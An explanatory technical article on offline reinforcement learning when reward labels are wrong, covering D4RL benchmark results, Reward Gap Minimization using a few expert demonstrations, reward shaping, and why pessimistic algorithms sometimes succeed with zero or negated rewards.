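# Wrong reward labels in offline reinforcement learning and their correction from a few expert demonstrations

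## Offline reinforcement learning, reward labels and expert demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, usually a neural network, to make a series of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. The reward is a number attached to each decision, and the learning algorithm receives no other description of the task. In the ordinary, online form, the program acts, collects rewards, adjusts and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm has to learn how to behave from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, with no further interaction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives medicine as an example. A half-trained program cannot be allowed to treat patients, but hospitals hold long records of what physicians did and what happened next.

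Such records do not always come with reliable rewards. Somebody has to supply the rewards, and may get them wrong, leave most of them at zero or borrow them from another task. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to correct the rewards using a few recordings of an expert doing the task well.

### States, actions and returns

For example, the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation describes a simulated two-legged robot, confined to a vertical plane, that must walk to the right. Its state is 17 numbers: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and joints, and how fast each of these is changing. An action is six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each joint. After each action, the simulator advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a new state and a reward. The reward is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode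 ends when the robot falls or leans too far, or after 1,000 steps.

One step of this process is a transition (s, a, r, s′), made up of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. A sequence of transitions is a trajectory. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. This set-up is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities T(s′|s, a) of moving from one state to the next, a distribution μ₀ of starting states, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

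The discounted return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards with later ones shrunk:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The aim of reinforcement learning is to find a policy that maximizes expected discounted return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its undiscounted value.

### What goes wrong when the data are fixed

An offline dataset is a large collection of transitions that another policy, the behaviour policy, generated earlier. The behaviour policy might be a person, an older controller, or a mixture of several. Each transition includes a number r, its reward label. This label may differ from the true reward, which expresses the intended task and which people ultimately use to judge the learned policy.

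Suppose for the moment that every label is right. Offline learning is still hard, because a policy can only beat the behaviour in the data by departing from it, and the data do not show what happens then. The trouble enters through the value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. A common way to train it is to push Q(s, a) towards

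r + γ · (the largest value of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′).

The dataset contains the state s′ but not most of the actions a′. The network extrapolates values for those missing actions, some too high and some too low, and taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high. The error then feeds into the values of earlier states. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the result as gross overestimation, followed by policies that exploit nonexistent value. In online training, the robot would try the overrated torque and fall over, and the next update would lower the estimate, but offline training includes no such trial to correct the error.

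An algorithm that works well online can fail when it learns only from a fixed dataset. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) trained one such algorithm, soft actor-critic, on recordings of a simulated two-legged "halfcheetah" running at a mediocre level. On a scale where random actions score about 0 and an expert about 100, soft actor-critic scored −4.3, while simply copying the recorded actions scored 36.1.

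The usual response is pessimism, which means penalising a policy for going where the dataset has little or no data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes methods that keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy from methods that learn a lower bound on the true value. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) adds further variants, including penalising rarely visited state-action pairs and pruning infrequent actions. All these methods discourage the policy from leaving the data, but they don't check whether the labels in the data are right and can't supply good behaviour that the dataset lacks. Levine and colleagues assume that the data cover the high-reward regions well enough, and remark that they know of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

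### Visitation distributions

Much of what follows compares policies by where they go, which calls for a precise account of "where". The visitation distribution of a policy π gives the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair of state and action:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and the probabilities are those of a robot that starts from μ₀ and follows π. The factor (1 − γ) is there because the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). With it, the whole distribution sums to 1.

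Expected return is then an average reward under this distribution. Multiply d^π(s, a) by r(s, a), add over all pairs, and swap the order of the sums:

Σ d^π(s, a) r(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[r(sₜ, aₜ)] = (1 − γ) × expected discounted return.

For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each upright step and 0 after a fall, it falls after exactly 100 steps, and γ is 0.99. Upright state-action pairs make up 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of its visitation distribution, so its average reward is about 0.63. Its discounted return is about 63, and multiplying that by (1 − γ) = 0.01 gives the same average reward. Since (1 − γ) is constant, the policy with the highest average reward under its own visitation distribution also has the highest return. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing one of the visitation distributions that the robot's physics permits.

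### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

An f-divergence measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q. Take the ratio p/q at each point, pass it through a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average the results under q:

D_f(p‖q) = E_q[ f(p/q) ].

If p and q agree everywhere, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is zero. Different choices of f give different divergences. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Reward Gap Minimization (RGM), uses two of them. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q). Choosing f(x) = ½(x − 1)² gives half the chi-squared divergence, ½ Σ (p − q)²/q.

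The KL and chi-squared divergences between two distributions depend on their order. Let p put probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 on two outcomes, and let q put 0.5 on each. The KL divergence of p from q is 0.37, and that of q from p is 0.51. The chi-squared divergences, in the same order, are 0.32 and 0.89. The second figure is larger in each case because it involves dividing by the small probability 0.1. If an outcome has positive probability under p but zero under q, the KL and chi-squared divergences of p from q are both infinite.

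That property makes an f-divergence a natural form of pessimism. Write d^D for the distribution of pairs in the dataset. RGM's cautious learner maximises

E[r(s, a)] under d^π, minus α · D_f(d^π‖d^D),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A policy that wanders off the data pays heavily for it. Evaluating this expression directly would need samples from the new policy, which is why RGM works with a dual form that uses recorded data alone.

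### Copying, inferring and nesting

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, without using rewards. Small errors compound because a mistake puts the robot in a state the demonstrator never visited, where the next prediction is worse. Levine and colleagues restate a bound on this effect. If the copy errs with probability ε on states like those in its training data, the expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow like H²ε. If it were possible to collect correct actions for the states the copy itself reaches, the growth would be only Hε. With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the first bound allows a mistake at every step, and the second allows one in the whole episode. This is a worst case, and cloning often does better in practice. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and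 colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets and found that cloning, once tuned, was substantially more competitive than its low place on earlier leaderboards suggested.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually by looking for a reward under which that behaviour would be optimal. The inferred reward can then guide action in states the expert never reached. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so any method needs a further principle for choosing among candidates. Li and colleagues motivate RGM by arguing that earlier offline versions depend heavily on the quantity and quality of the demonstrations. Reward correction is closely related, but it starts from the labels already in the dataset and learns a term to add to each.

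Bi-level optimisation nests one problem inside another. The outer problem chooses x, the inner problem finds the best y for that x, and the outer objective depends on that y. Suppose the inner problem is to minimise (y − 2x)² over y, and the outer problem is to choose x to minimise (y − 6)². The inner solution is y = 2x, so the best x is 3. The outer objective depends on x only through y, so differentiating it with respect to x while holding y fixed gives zero for every x. Reward correction has the same structure, with the reward in place of x and the trained policy in place of y. The inner problem finds the pessimistic policy for a given reward, and the outer problem chooses the reward so that this policy matches the expert data.

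### The D4RL locomotion datasets

Most measurements in this field use D4RL, a collection of datasets that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. The part most relevant to reward correction covers three simulated robots that must move forward: the one-legged hopper, the halfcheetah and the walker described above. Each robot has four main datasets of differing quality.

| Dataset | How Fu and colleagues made it | Transitions |
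|---|---|---|
| random | Ran a policy with random initial weights | 1,000,000 |
| medium | Trained a policy online with soft actor-critic, stopped early and recorded the result | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | Kept everything the learner had recorded on its way to the medium level | 200,920 (hopper), 101,000 (halfcheetah), 100,930 (walker) |
| medium-expert | Mixed expert and weaker data in equal parts | 2,000,000 |

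According to Li and colleagues, the medium policy performs about a third as well as the expert. They drew the demonstrations for RGM from another dataset, which contains only expert data.

To compare robots, Fu and colleagues rescale each policy's average return, this time without discounting:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

A score of 0 corresponds to the return of uniformly random actions over 100 episodes, and 100 to that of an expert policy fully trained online with soft actor-critic. For the walker, the expert's return is about 4,592. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. In experiments with corrupted labels, researchers corrupt only the training data and still compute the score from the original reward, which they treat as the true one.

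Scores from different releases of D4RL are not comparable. Behaviour cloning on the hopper's medium dataset scores 29.0 in Fu and colleagues' paper and 52.9 in the RGM paper, which uses version 2 of the data, though differences in training code may account for some of the gap. Omi and colleagues note that papers have nonetheless copied results across versions. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, still call D4RL the default for offline reinforcement learning, though its datasets depend on software that nobody maintains. Their collection regenerates D4RL's navigation and manipulation tasks, but its locomotion datasets are new and use stronger experts. The walker expert earns 1.49 times the return of D4RL's, so a score of 100 is harder to reach on the new scale.

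### Doubtful labels, few demonstrations, no interaction

Li and colleagues define the problem for RGM with two inputs. The first is a large dataset D of transitions (s, a, r̃, s′), where r̃ is a reward label that may not match the true reward r. The second is a very small expert dataset D^E of states and actions from someone or something that does the task well. The learner must produce a policy with a high expected return under r without observing r or interacting with the environment.

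In the locomotion experiments, D^E is a single trajectory of 1,000 steps, while D contains up to two million transitions. Li and colleagues justify using one trajectory on the grounds that these simulated tasks are deterministic. For two robot-arm tasks with more randomness, they used 9,666 and 23,207 expert samples.

An engineer with a simulator would fix a bad reward by trial and error, repeatedly changing a weight, training a policy and watching how the robot behaves. In offline learning, the engineer can't run the new policy to watch the robot. Even where such tests are allowed, they take a lot of work. The walker's reward has three weights, so trying every combination of five values for each would mean training 125 policies and testing each one on several walks.

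The dataset cannot easily replace the test either. Scoring each policy by the labels in D is circular because those labels are in doubt. Off-policy evaluation, which uses old data to estimate a new policy's return, has the same problem because it estimates return under those labels. Fu and colleagues also considered it too unreliable to base a benchmark on in 2020. They cite a 2017 advertising contest in which, despite an enormous dataset, the estimates were so noisy that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

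Even researchers who trust their rewards have often relied on a simulator in work they call offline. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that earlier methods frequently used extensive, undocumented online evaluation to choose their settings. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) avoids some of this by fixing one configuration for each family of tasks, because a practitioner could not choose settings by their returns in the environment. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and chooses settings from the dataset alone, but it still aims to maximise return, so it needs a reward worth maximising.

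Expert data let us compare a trained policy's visitation distribution with the expert's without knowing the true reward. Li and colleagues define the reward gap as the f-divergence between these two distributions.

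## How wrong reward labels lead a policy away from the expert

A wrong reward label does harm only if it changes what the trained policy does. Li and colleagues measured this harm in three standard offline algorithms. TD3+BC trains a policy to choose high-value actions and penalises it for departing from the recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values from the recorded actions alone, then copies those it estimates to be better than average. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the dataset.

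### Kinds of error

Sparse labels are, in principle, the mildest case. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a reward defines the task and can also supply "bread crumbs" that make the task quicker to learn. A label that stays at zero until the robot reaches a goal defines the task correctly but gives no guidance along the way. In AntMaze, a part of D4RL, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze, which takes about 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end is discounted to about 0.00004 of its full value at the start. All three algorithms scored 0 on the two AntMaze datasets that Li and colleagues tried. On two robot-arm tasks of about 150 steps, where the final reward keeps 0.22 of its value, the algorithms succeeded in 50 to 87 per cent of attempts. The zeros are partly due to the set-up, however. The papers that introduced IQL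 and CQL report AntMaze results with 1 subtracted from every reward, so that each step short of the goal is penalised, whereas Li and colleagues left the rewards unchanged.

Labels borrowed from another task can change the best policy. If the target task is to make a robot stand and the extra data come from a robot learning to run, the borrowed labels reward speed. One remedy, a method called CDS, relabels the borrowed data with the target task's reward function, but someone must be able to write that function down. A variant, CDS+UDS, sets the borrowed labels to zero, which is also wrong wherever the borrowed data contain good behaviour. For a four-legged robot learning to walk with extra data from running, Li and colleagues report an average return of 528 with relabelling and 156 with zeros, out of a possible 1,000. With extra data from jumping, the averages were almost equal, at 534 and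 522. These averages vary a good deal between runs.

Random noise and systematic error can't be told apart in a single label, but they have different effects over many labels. Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 or 10 to the D4RL rewards, where the walker expert earns about 4.6 per step. Such noise leaves the average label correct, so a learner with enough similar transitions can average it out. In a small grid world, they instead used labels that correctly penalize the robot for entering a fire but also wrongly penalize it for entering certain harmless squares. That error recurs on every visit, so more data only reinforces it.

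When the sign of every reward label is flipped, the worst behaviour gets the highest total reward. The walker's true reward is mostly positive while it stays upright, so its flipped reward is mostly negative. A fall ends the episode and stops these negative rewards. The labels therefore favour a robot that falls at once, or one that runs backwards fast enough to make its flipped reward positive.

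### How one wrong label spreads

A robot starts in the first of four cells in a row, A, B, C and D, with a goal beyond D. In each cell it can move forward or give up, which ends the episode. Moving forward from D earns 10, and the other forward moves earn 0. Giving up earns 2 in A and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor is 0.9. One wrong label then gives moving forward from C a reward of −10 instead of 0.

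| Cell | Value of moving forward, true labels | Value of moving forward, one wrong label | Value of giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.29 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The values in the table come from applying the value update backwards from D. In C, moving forward is now worth −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, so giving up is better and the cell's value drops from 9 to 0. B's value then also drops to 0, which makes moving forward from A worth 0, so the robot gives up there for a reward of 2. An expert would keep moving forward from A. The robot makes the wrong decision there even though every label in A is correct and the wrong label is two cells ahead.

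A reward label that is too high spreads to earlier states more easily than one that is too low, because the value update takes a maximum. If a second route led from B to D, the maximum would select it, and the low label in C would do no harm in A. By contrast, the maximum selects a label that is too high. At γ = 0.99, an excess of 10 adds about 3.7 to the value of a state 100 steps earlier, provided the robot can reliably get from that state to the mislabeled one.

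### Why the size of an error misleads

One might try to measure misspecification by subtracting the true reward from each label and averaging the differences. The corridor shows why this fails. Give every cell a number Φ, called its potential, with Φ = 50 in B and 0 everywhere else, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the true reward of every transition. Moving from A to B gains 45, and leaving B in any way loses 50. These changes dwarf the single error of −10, but moving forward from A is still worth exactly 7.29, since 45 + 0.9 × (8.1 − 50) = 7.29. The robot behaves just as before.

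This is potential-based shaping. When the additions are discounted and summed along a trajectory, each +γΦ(s′) cancels with the −γΦ(s′) from the next step, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse, that without more knowledge of the task, any change to the reward other than such shaping or positive linear rescaling may produce a worse policy.

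A bonus meant to help a policy reach its goal can stop it from getting there. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a bicycle that receives −1 for every move and 100 for reaching a goal to its right. If each move to the right earns an extra 3, moving right and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step to the right, moving back loses the 3 again, and the loop earns −2, as it did originally. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

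Shaping can also limit the damage from errors that would otherwise ruin the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) derives the potential from preferences between images. With a simulated labeller that gave the wrong preference every time, the learner still came to optimise the true sparse reward. But it did so by exploring online, which an offline learner cannot do.

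Several distances between reward functions ignore these harmless differences. EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), puts both rewards into a standard form that removes shaping, then compares them by correlation, which ignores scale. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that the EPIC distance gives an upper bound on the difference in performance between the resulting policies, and that a later family, STARC, gives both upper and lower bounds. But all of these distances compare a candidate reward with the true reward, which is not available here.

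Some tasks have no true Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current transition. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and must press the red button in one room and the blue button in the other. Either room can be the red one. Because the robot's actions do not affect where it goes next, a policy's return is the sum of what each room contributes. The returns of red–blue and blue–red therefore add up to the same total as those of red–red and blue–blue. If the two acceptable policies are both optimal, the two unacceptable ones must be optimal too. Abel and colleagues give this pattern as an example, along with the grid-world task "always move the same direction", in which any direction will do. In small random environments, under nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets of acceptable policies that no Markov reward could single out.

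Li and colleagues cite this impossibility result by Abel and colleagues as a reason not to measure the gap by learning an explicit stand-in for the true reward. The reason is weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues themselves assume a true reward r(s, a), and RGM learns a Markov reward too. The result also concerns sets and rankings of policies, whereas RGM has to reproduce one expert's behaviour. Shaping is the better argument, because two rewards with very different values can produce the same behaviour.

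### The reward gap

RGM's definition starts from a candidate reward r̂, on which the cautious learner trains a policy. The reward gap is then

D_f(d^π̂ ‖ d*),

where d^π̂ is the visitation distribution of that policy and d* is that of the policy that is optimal for the true reward. Since nobody can observe d*, Li and colleagues put the expert's visitation distribution in its place.

An example with one state and two actions, left and right, shows what the gap depends on. Each action makes up half the dataset, the expert goes left 90 per cent of the time, and the penalty strength α is 1. With a KL penalty, the cautious policy chooses each action in proportion to its share of the data times e^r̂.

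| Reward for left, right | Cautious policy goes left | Reward gap (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (true reward) | 73% | 0.11 |
| 101, 100 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 2.2, 0 | 90% | 0.00 |
| 0, 1 | 27% | 1.13 |

Adding 100 to both rewards does not change the gap, while swapping a 1 and a 0 multiplies it by ten. The true reward does not have the smallest gap, because caution keeps the policy near the half-and-half data and a reward that exaggerates the advantage of going left brings it closer to the expert. The reward gap therefore measures how the reward, the dataset and the strength of caution together affect behaviour, and a reward that closes the gap may be a poor estimate of the true one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) ranks criteria for judging an inferred reward from weak ones, which require only the right optimal actions, to strong ones, which require the right numbers, and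 the reward gap belongs near the weak end.

The KL gap also doesn't measure how much true reward the policy loses by departing from the expert. In the corridor, the gap is infinite because the misled robot gives up in A, which the expert never does. It would still be infinite if giving up reduced the robot's true reward only slightly.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses "reward gap" in a different sense, to mean the difference between the given and the true reward at a single state and action. It averages the absolute size of this difference over the state-action pairs the policy visits. By that measure, the reward of 101 and 100 is badly misaligned.

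### The damage to standard algorithms

Li and colleagues compared the three algorithms on twelve D4RL datasets with the original reward labels, with half the signs flipped, and with all the signs flipped. Each table cell gives the three results in that order. The first four rows average over hopper, halfcheetah and walker, and the last row averages over all twelve datasets. Li and colleagues took some of the scores from the papers that introduced TD3+BC and IQL, and got the rest by running each method's published code.

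| Dataset | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 7.0 / −1.0 / −3.1 | 8.3 / 1.3 / 0.9 | 12.2 / 0.5 / −12.8 | 2.3 |
| medium | 63.8 / 26.3 / 18.6 | 64.0 / 48.3 / 31.0 | 58.3 / 57.0 / 6.2 | 56.9 |
| medium-replay | 62.4 / 21.0 / 4.9 | 70.9 / 7.9 / 0.8 | 72.6 / 15.1 / −0.4 | 26.9 |
| medium-expert | 99.6 / 43.6 / 10.3 | 95.9 / 70.3 / 23.4 | 101.9 / 69.5 / 13.1 | 71.7 |
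| All twelve | 58.2 / 22.5 / 7.7 | 59.8 / 32.0 / 14.0 | 61.3 / 35.5 / 1.5 | 39.5 |

Three of the overall means that Li and colleagues print differ slightly from the averages of their own twelve scores: 24.6 for TD3+BC with half the signs flipped, and 60.5 and −0.3 for CQL with true and fully flipped labels. The differences are too small to change the comparison with cloning. Each algorithm beats cloning by about 20 points with true labels but falls below it with half the signs flipped. With labels this bad, ignoring them and copying the data would have worked better on average.

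The drop in score depends heavily on the dataset. With the reward signs flipped, CQL's score falls only from 58.3 to 57.0 on the medium data, but by more than three-quarters on medium-replay. Each medium dataset comes from a single policy, so a learner that stays close to the data behaves much like that policy whatever the labels are. The medium-replay datasets mix behaviour from every stage of training, so the learner needs the labels to tell good behaviour from bad.

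The most striking exception is IQL on the walker's medium-expert data, where it scores 109.6 with true labels and 108.3 with half the signs flipped. Cloning reaches 107.5 there, so even perfect labels add little. With all the signs flipped, IQL falls to 20.9. Oddly, TD3+BC on the hopper's medium data scores higher with all the signs flipped (37.3) than with half of them flipped (13.7). Li, Misra and colleagues also found cases in which offline algorithms do well on zero, random or negated rewards.

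### Half-flipped labels are not half right

Li and colleagues call the half-flipped labels "partially correct", on the grounds that half of them still give the right signal. This is true of the labels one by one, but a value network learns from averages over similar transitions. If each sign flips independently with probability p, a true reward r becomes, on average,

(1 − p) · r + p · (−r) = (1 − 2p) · r.

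With a quarter of the signs flipped, the average label is half the true reward, and the best policy is unchanged. With three-quarters flipped, the average label is minus half the true reward. With exactly half flipped, the average label is zero for every state and action, so it doesn't show the learner which actions are better. The remaining noise is as large as the true reward, and because it is fixed in the dataset, the learner trains on the same wrong signs on every pass.

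Li and colleagues write that they "randomly flip the sign of 50% original rewards", and their code's README gives no further detail about the procedure. The expected value of every label is zero whether they chose exactly half of the transitions at random or flipped each reward's sign independently with probability 1/2.

The scores fit this reading. If half-flipped labels carried usable guidance, the algorithms should beat cloning at least modestly. CQL's average is almost the same as cloning's on the medium data, at 57.0 against 56.9, and close to it on medium-expert. On medium-replay, all three algorithms score below cloning, which suggests that the noise itself does harm. The setting would be more accurately called "no reward plus noise". It gives little evidence about labels that are mostly right but wrong in a few places, like the harmless squares in the grid world.

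It also makes one comparison in the RGM paper uneven. Li and colleagues compare RGM's mean of 45.0 under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10 with the best baseline mean of 35.5 when half the reward signs are flipped. The Gaussian labels are right on average, whereas the flipped ones average to zero.

### Learned rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often get reward labels from a learned reward model, a network that estimates rewards from human preferences, demonstrations or video. Its errors are seldom as bad as random sign flips. *SynIL* (2026) compares estimated and true rewards, each summed over 200 steps, on nine D4RL datasets. The correlation ranges from 0.53 on hopper medium-replay to 0.996 on halfcheetah medium-expert, and exceeds 0.8 on seven datasets. If the signs of a random half of the labels were flipped, the expected correlation would be zero.

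Better reward models do not reliably give better policies. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), several methods produced reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but offline training on 12 D4RL tasks with five seeds gave policies of similar performance whichever reward model was used. By contrast, *RoboReward* (2026), which covers reward models that score robot behavior from images and text, reports that more accurate rewards led to better policies in simulation and on real robots, and that even small mistakes could matter.

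The learning algorithm may account for part of the disagreement. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes policies trained offline for simulated manipulation tasks, using rewards from a vision-language model. With the same reward, IQL succeeded in 53 per cent of trials on a closing-and-locking task, and FQL, another offline algorithm, succeeded in 92 per cent. The researchers conclude that FQL is more robust to the labelling errors on that task. However, FQL did worse than IQL on two tasks with cubes.

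*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) theoretically analyzes reward errors in language models trained by policy gradient, a method that directly raises the probability of outputs with high reward. It classifies the errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. Giving mediocre outputs too low a reward, for example, can speed up learning by steering the model away from them. Whether an error helps depends on the combination of the given reward, the starting policy and the learning algorithm. The theory does not cover offline training, but the D4RL scores show a similar dependence. The same sign flips lowered CQL's score by 1.3 points on the medium data and by 57 on medium-replay.

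## Why offline training sometimes succeeds with wrong rewards

CQL lost little on the medium data because it stayed close to a single decent policy. But some offline algorithms trained on wrong labels do far better than the policy that recorded the data, which staying close to that policy can't explain. On the hopper's medium dataset, behaviour cloning scores 53.3, while the algorithm ATAC scored 84.8 with the true rewards and 94.0 with every reward set to zero. Li, Misra and colleagues reported this result in 2023 and attributed it to pessimism combined with common ways of collecting data, which tend to end bad behaviour early.

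### Five algorithms and three kinds of wrong label

Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the reward labels with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated true rewards. They used 15 tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm problems, and 15 D4RL datasets, five for each of the three robots (the four main kinds and an expert dataset). They trained about 16,000 agents, including those used to choose settings. Each final score averages ten training runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

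Besides IQL and CQL, they tested three other algorithms. ATAC and PSPI train a policy against a value network that rates it as low as the data plausibly allow. The Decision Transformer predicts the next action from recent history and a target return, and does not explicitly maximise anything. ATAC gave the most striking results:

| Dataset | True | Zero | Random | Negated | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
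| hopper medium | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| walker medium | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 68.1 |
| hopper medium-replay | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| walker medium-replay | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 | 19.3 |
| halfcheetah medium | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |
| halfcheetah expert | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 92.9 |

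In all four hopper and walker rows, ATAC beat cloning even with negated labels, which are the exact opposite of the true rewards. But on another dataset for those robots, walker medium-expert, ATAC scored 72.7 with negated labels and cloning scored 103.0. On the halfcheetah, ATAC with wrong labels beat cloning by more than a point only on medium-replay with negated labels, where it scored 40.3 and cloning scored 35.9.

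### How pessimism can stand in for a reward

Li, Misra and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a 5×5 grid. An agent starts in a corner and has 20 steps to reach a key. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for every other move. Once at the key, the agent stays there with no further penalty. The dataset has 500 episodes. In 100 of them the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it runs into the same patch of lava. Recording stops at the lava, so only the successful episodes run to full length.

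Behavior cloning copies the most common action, so its agent walks into lava and gets a return of −1.19. A simple pessimistic algorithm called PEVI gets 0.92, the best possible return, whether the reward labels are true, zero, random or negated.

PEVI works backwards from the last step and gives any state with no recorded action a value below the worst possible return. The lava square is such a state because recording stopped there. Suppose every label is zero and the value given to such states is −1. The route to the key is then worth 0, while the route to the lava is worth −1 because it ends in one of these states. PEVI therefore picks the key, even though the labels don't favor it. With negated rewards as labels, touching the lava earns 1, but the value of the lava square drops to −2, which more than cancels the gain.

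Cloning fails here even though it takes only recorded actions, because the data include every step towards the lava. Avoiding the lava requires planning ahead, which is why Li, Misra and colleagues speak of a "survival instinct", an incentive to stay within the data over the long term.

They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r̃(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ 0.

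Here r̃ is the reward label, and c(s, a) is 0 for state-action pairs in the data and 1 for all others. Since c is never negative, a policy meets the constraint only if it never visits a pair outside the data.

The algorithm has no explicit constraint of this kind, so the proof derives it from pessimism. The labels determine the reward only where there are data. A pessimistic learner therefore has to do well under every reward that agrees with the labels there, including rewards that are very low everywhere else. One of these is r̃ − λc, which subtracts a penalty λ for each step outside the data. If λ is large, a policy can do well under this reward only if it almost never leaves the data. Assuming finitely many states and actions, Li, Misra and colleagues verify the required property for ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not for IQL or CQL.

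### Positive data bias

Staying inside the data helps only if the policies that manage it are good ones. To make this precise, let J(π) be the expected discounted return of π under the true reward, and π* the best policy. Take all policies that solve the constrained problem to within δ, meaning that their return under the labels is at most δ below the best and they exceed the constraint by at most δ. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for a set of possible labels if every such policy satisfies

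J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε + O(δ),

whichever labels from the set are in use, and for every δ ≥ 0. A small ε means that no labels in the set can do much damage. If ε is zero, the bias is infinite.

The main theorem assumes that the data cover everything the best policy does, the algorithm is pessimistic enough, and the data are 1/ε-positively biased. Under these assumptions, the learned policy's true return falls short of the best by at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more pessimism and more data. The discounted probability that the policy leaves the data also shrinks with more pessimism and more data. Li, Misra and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because either correct labels or positively biased data is enough.

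Data from an optimal policy alone have infinite bias, because a policy can stay within the data only by acting optimally. This guarantee can fail if the expert very occasionally does something terrible, since the data then include those actions, although such rare actions would hardly affect behavior cloning.

Data from poor policies can also be positively biased. This happens when longer trajectories are better, a pattern that Li, Misra and colleagues call length bias. Most of the hopper and walker datasets have it, because an episode ends when the robot falls. In the hopper's medium data, a trajectory's score is almost proportional to its length. Safety rules can have the same effect, for instance when a supervisor stops a robot before it does damage.

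### Where the effect fails

Every halfcheetah trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, so length does not distinguish good running from bad. A policy trained on the medium-expert dataset can therefore stay within the data by imitating either the mediocre runner or the expert. With negated reward labels, ATAC scored 41.0 on this dataset, almost the same as the mediocre runner's 40.7.

Training with wrong rewards fails on the medium-replay datasets for a related reason. Their mixture of policies includes many ways of staying upright. On the hopper's version, PSPI scored 101.4 with true labels and 31.0 with negated ones, yet in both cases the robot stayed up for all 1,000 steps of every episode. The hopper's bonus for being upright is worth about 31 on its own, so the robot trained on negated labels was evidently staying up without going anywhere. Pessimism was enough to prevent falls, but the robot needed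 informative labels to learn to move forward.

This reverses the usual advice to collect data as varied as possible. More varied data raise the best score achievable with correct labels, but they also increase the number of bad policies that training with wrong labels could select.

Li, Misra and colleagues propose estimating the bias of a dataset by training on all three kinds of wrong label:

estimated bias = Ĵ* / max{ Ĵ* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0 }.

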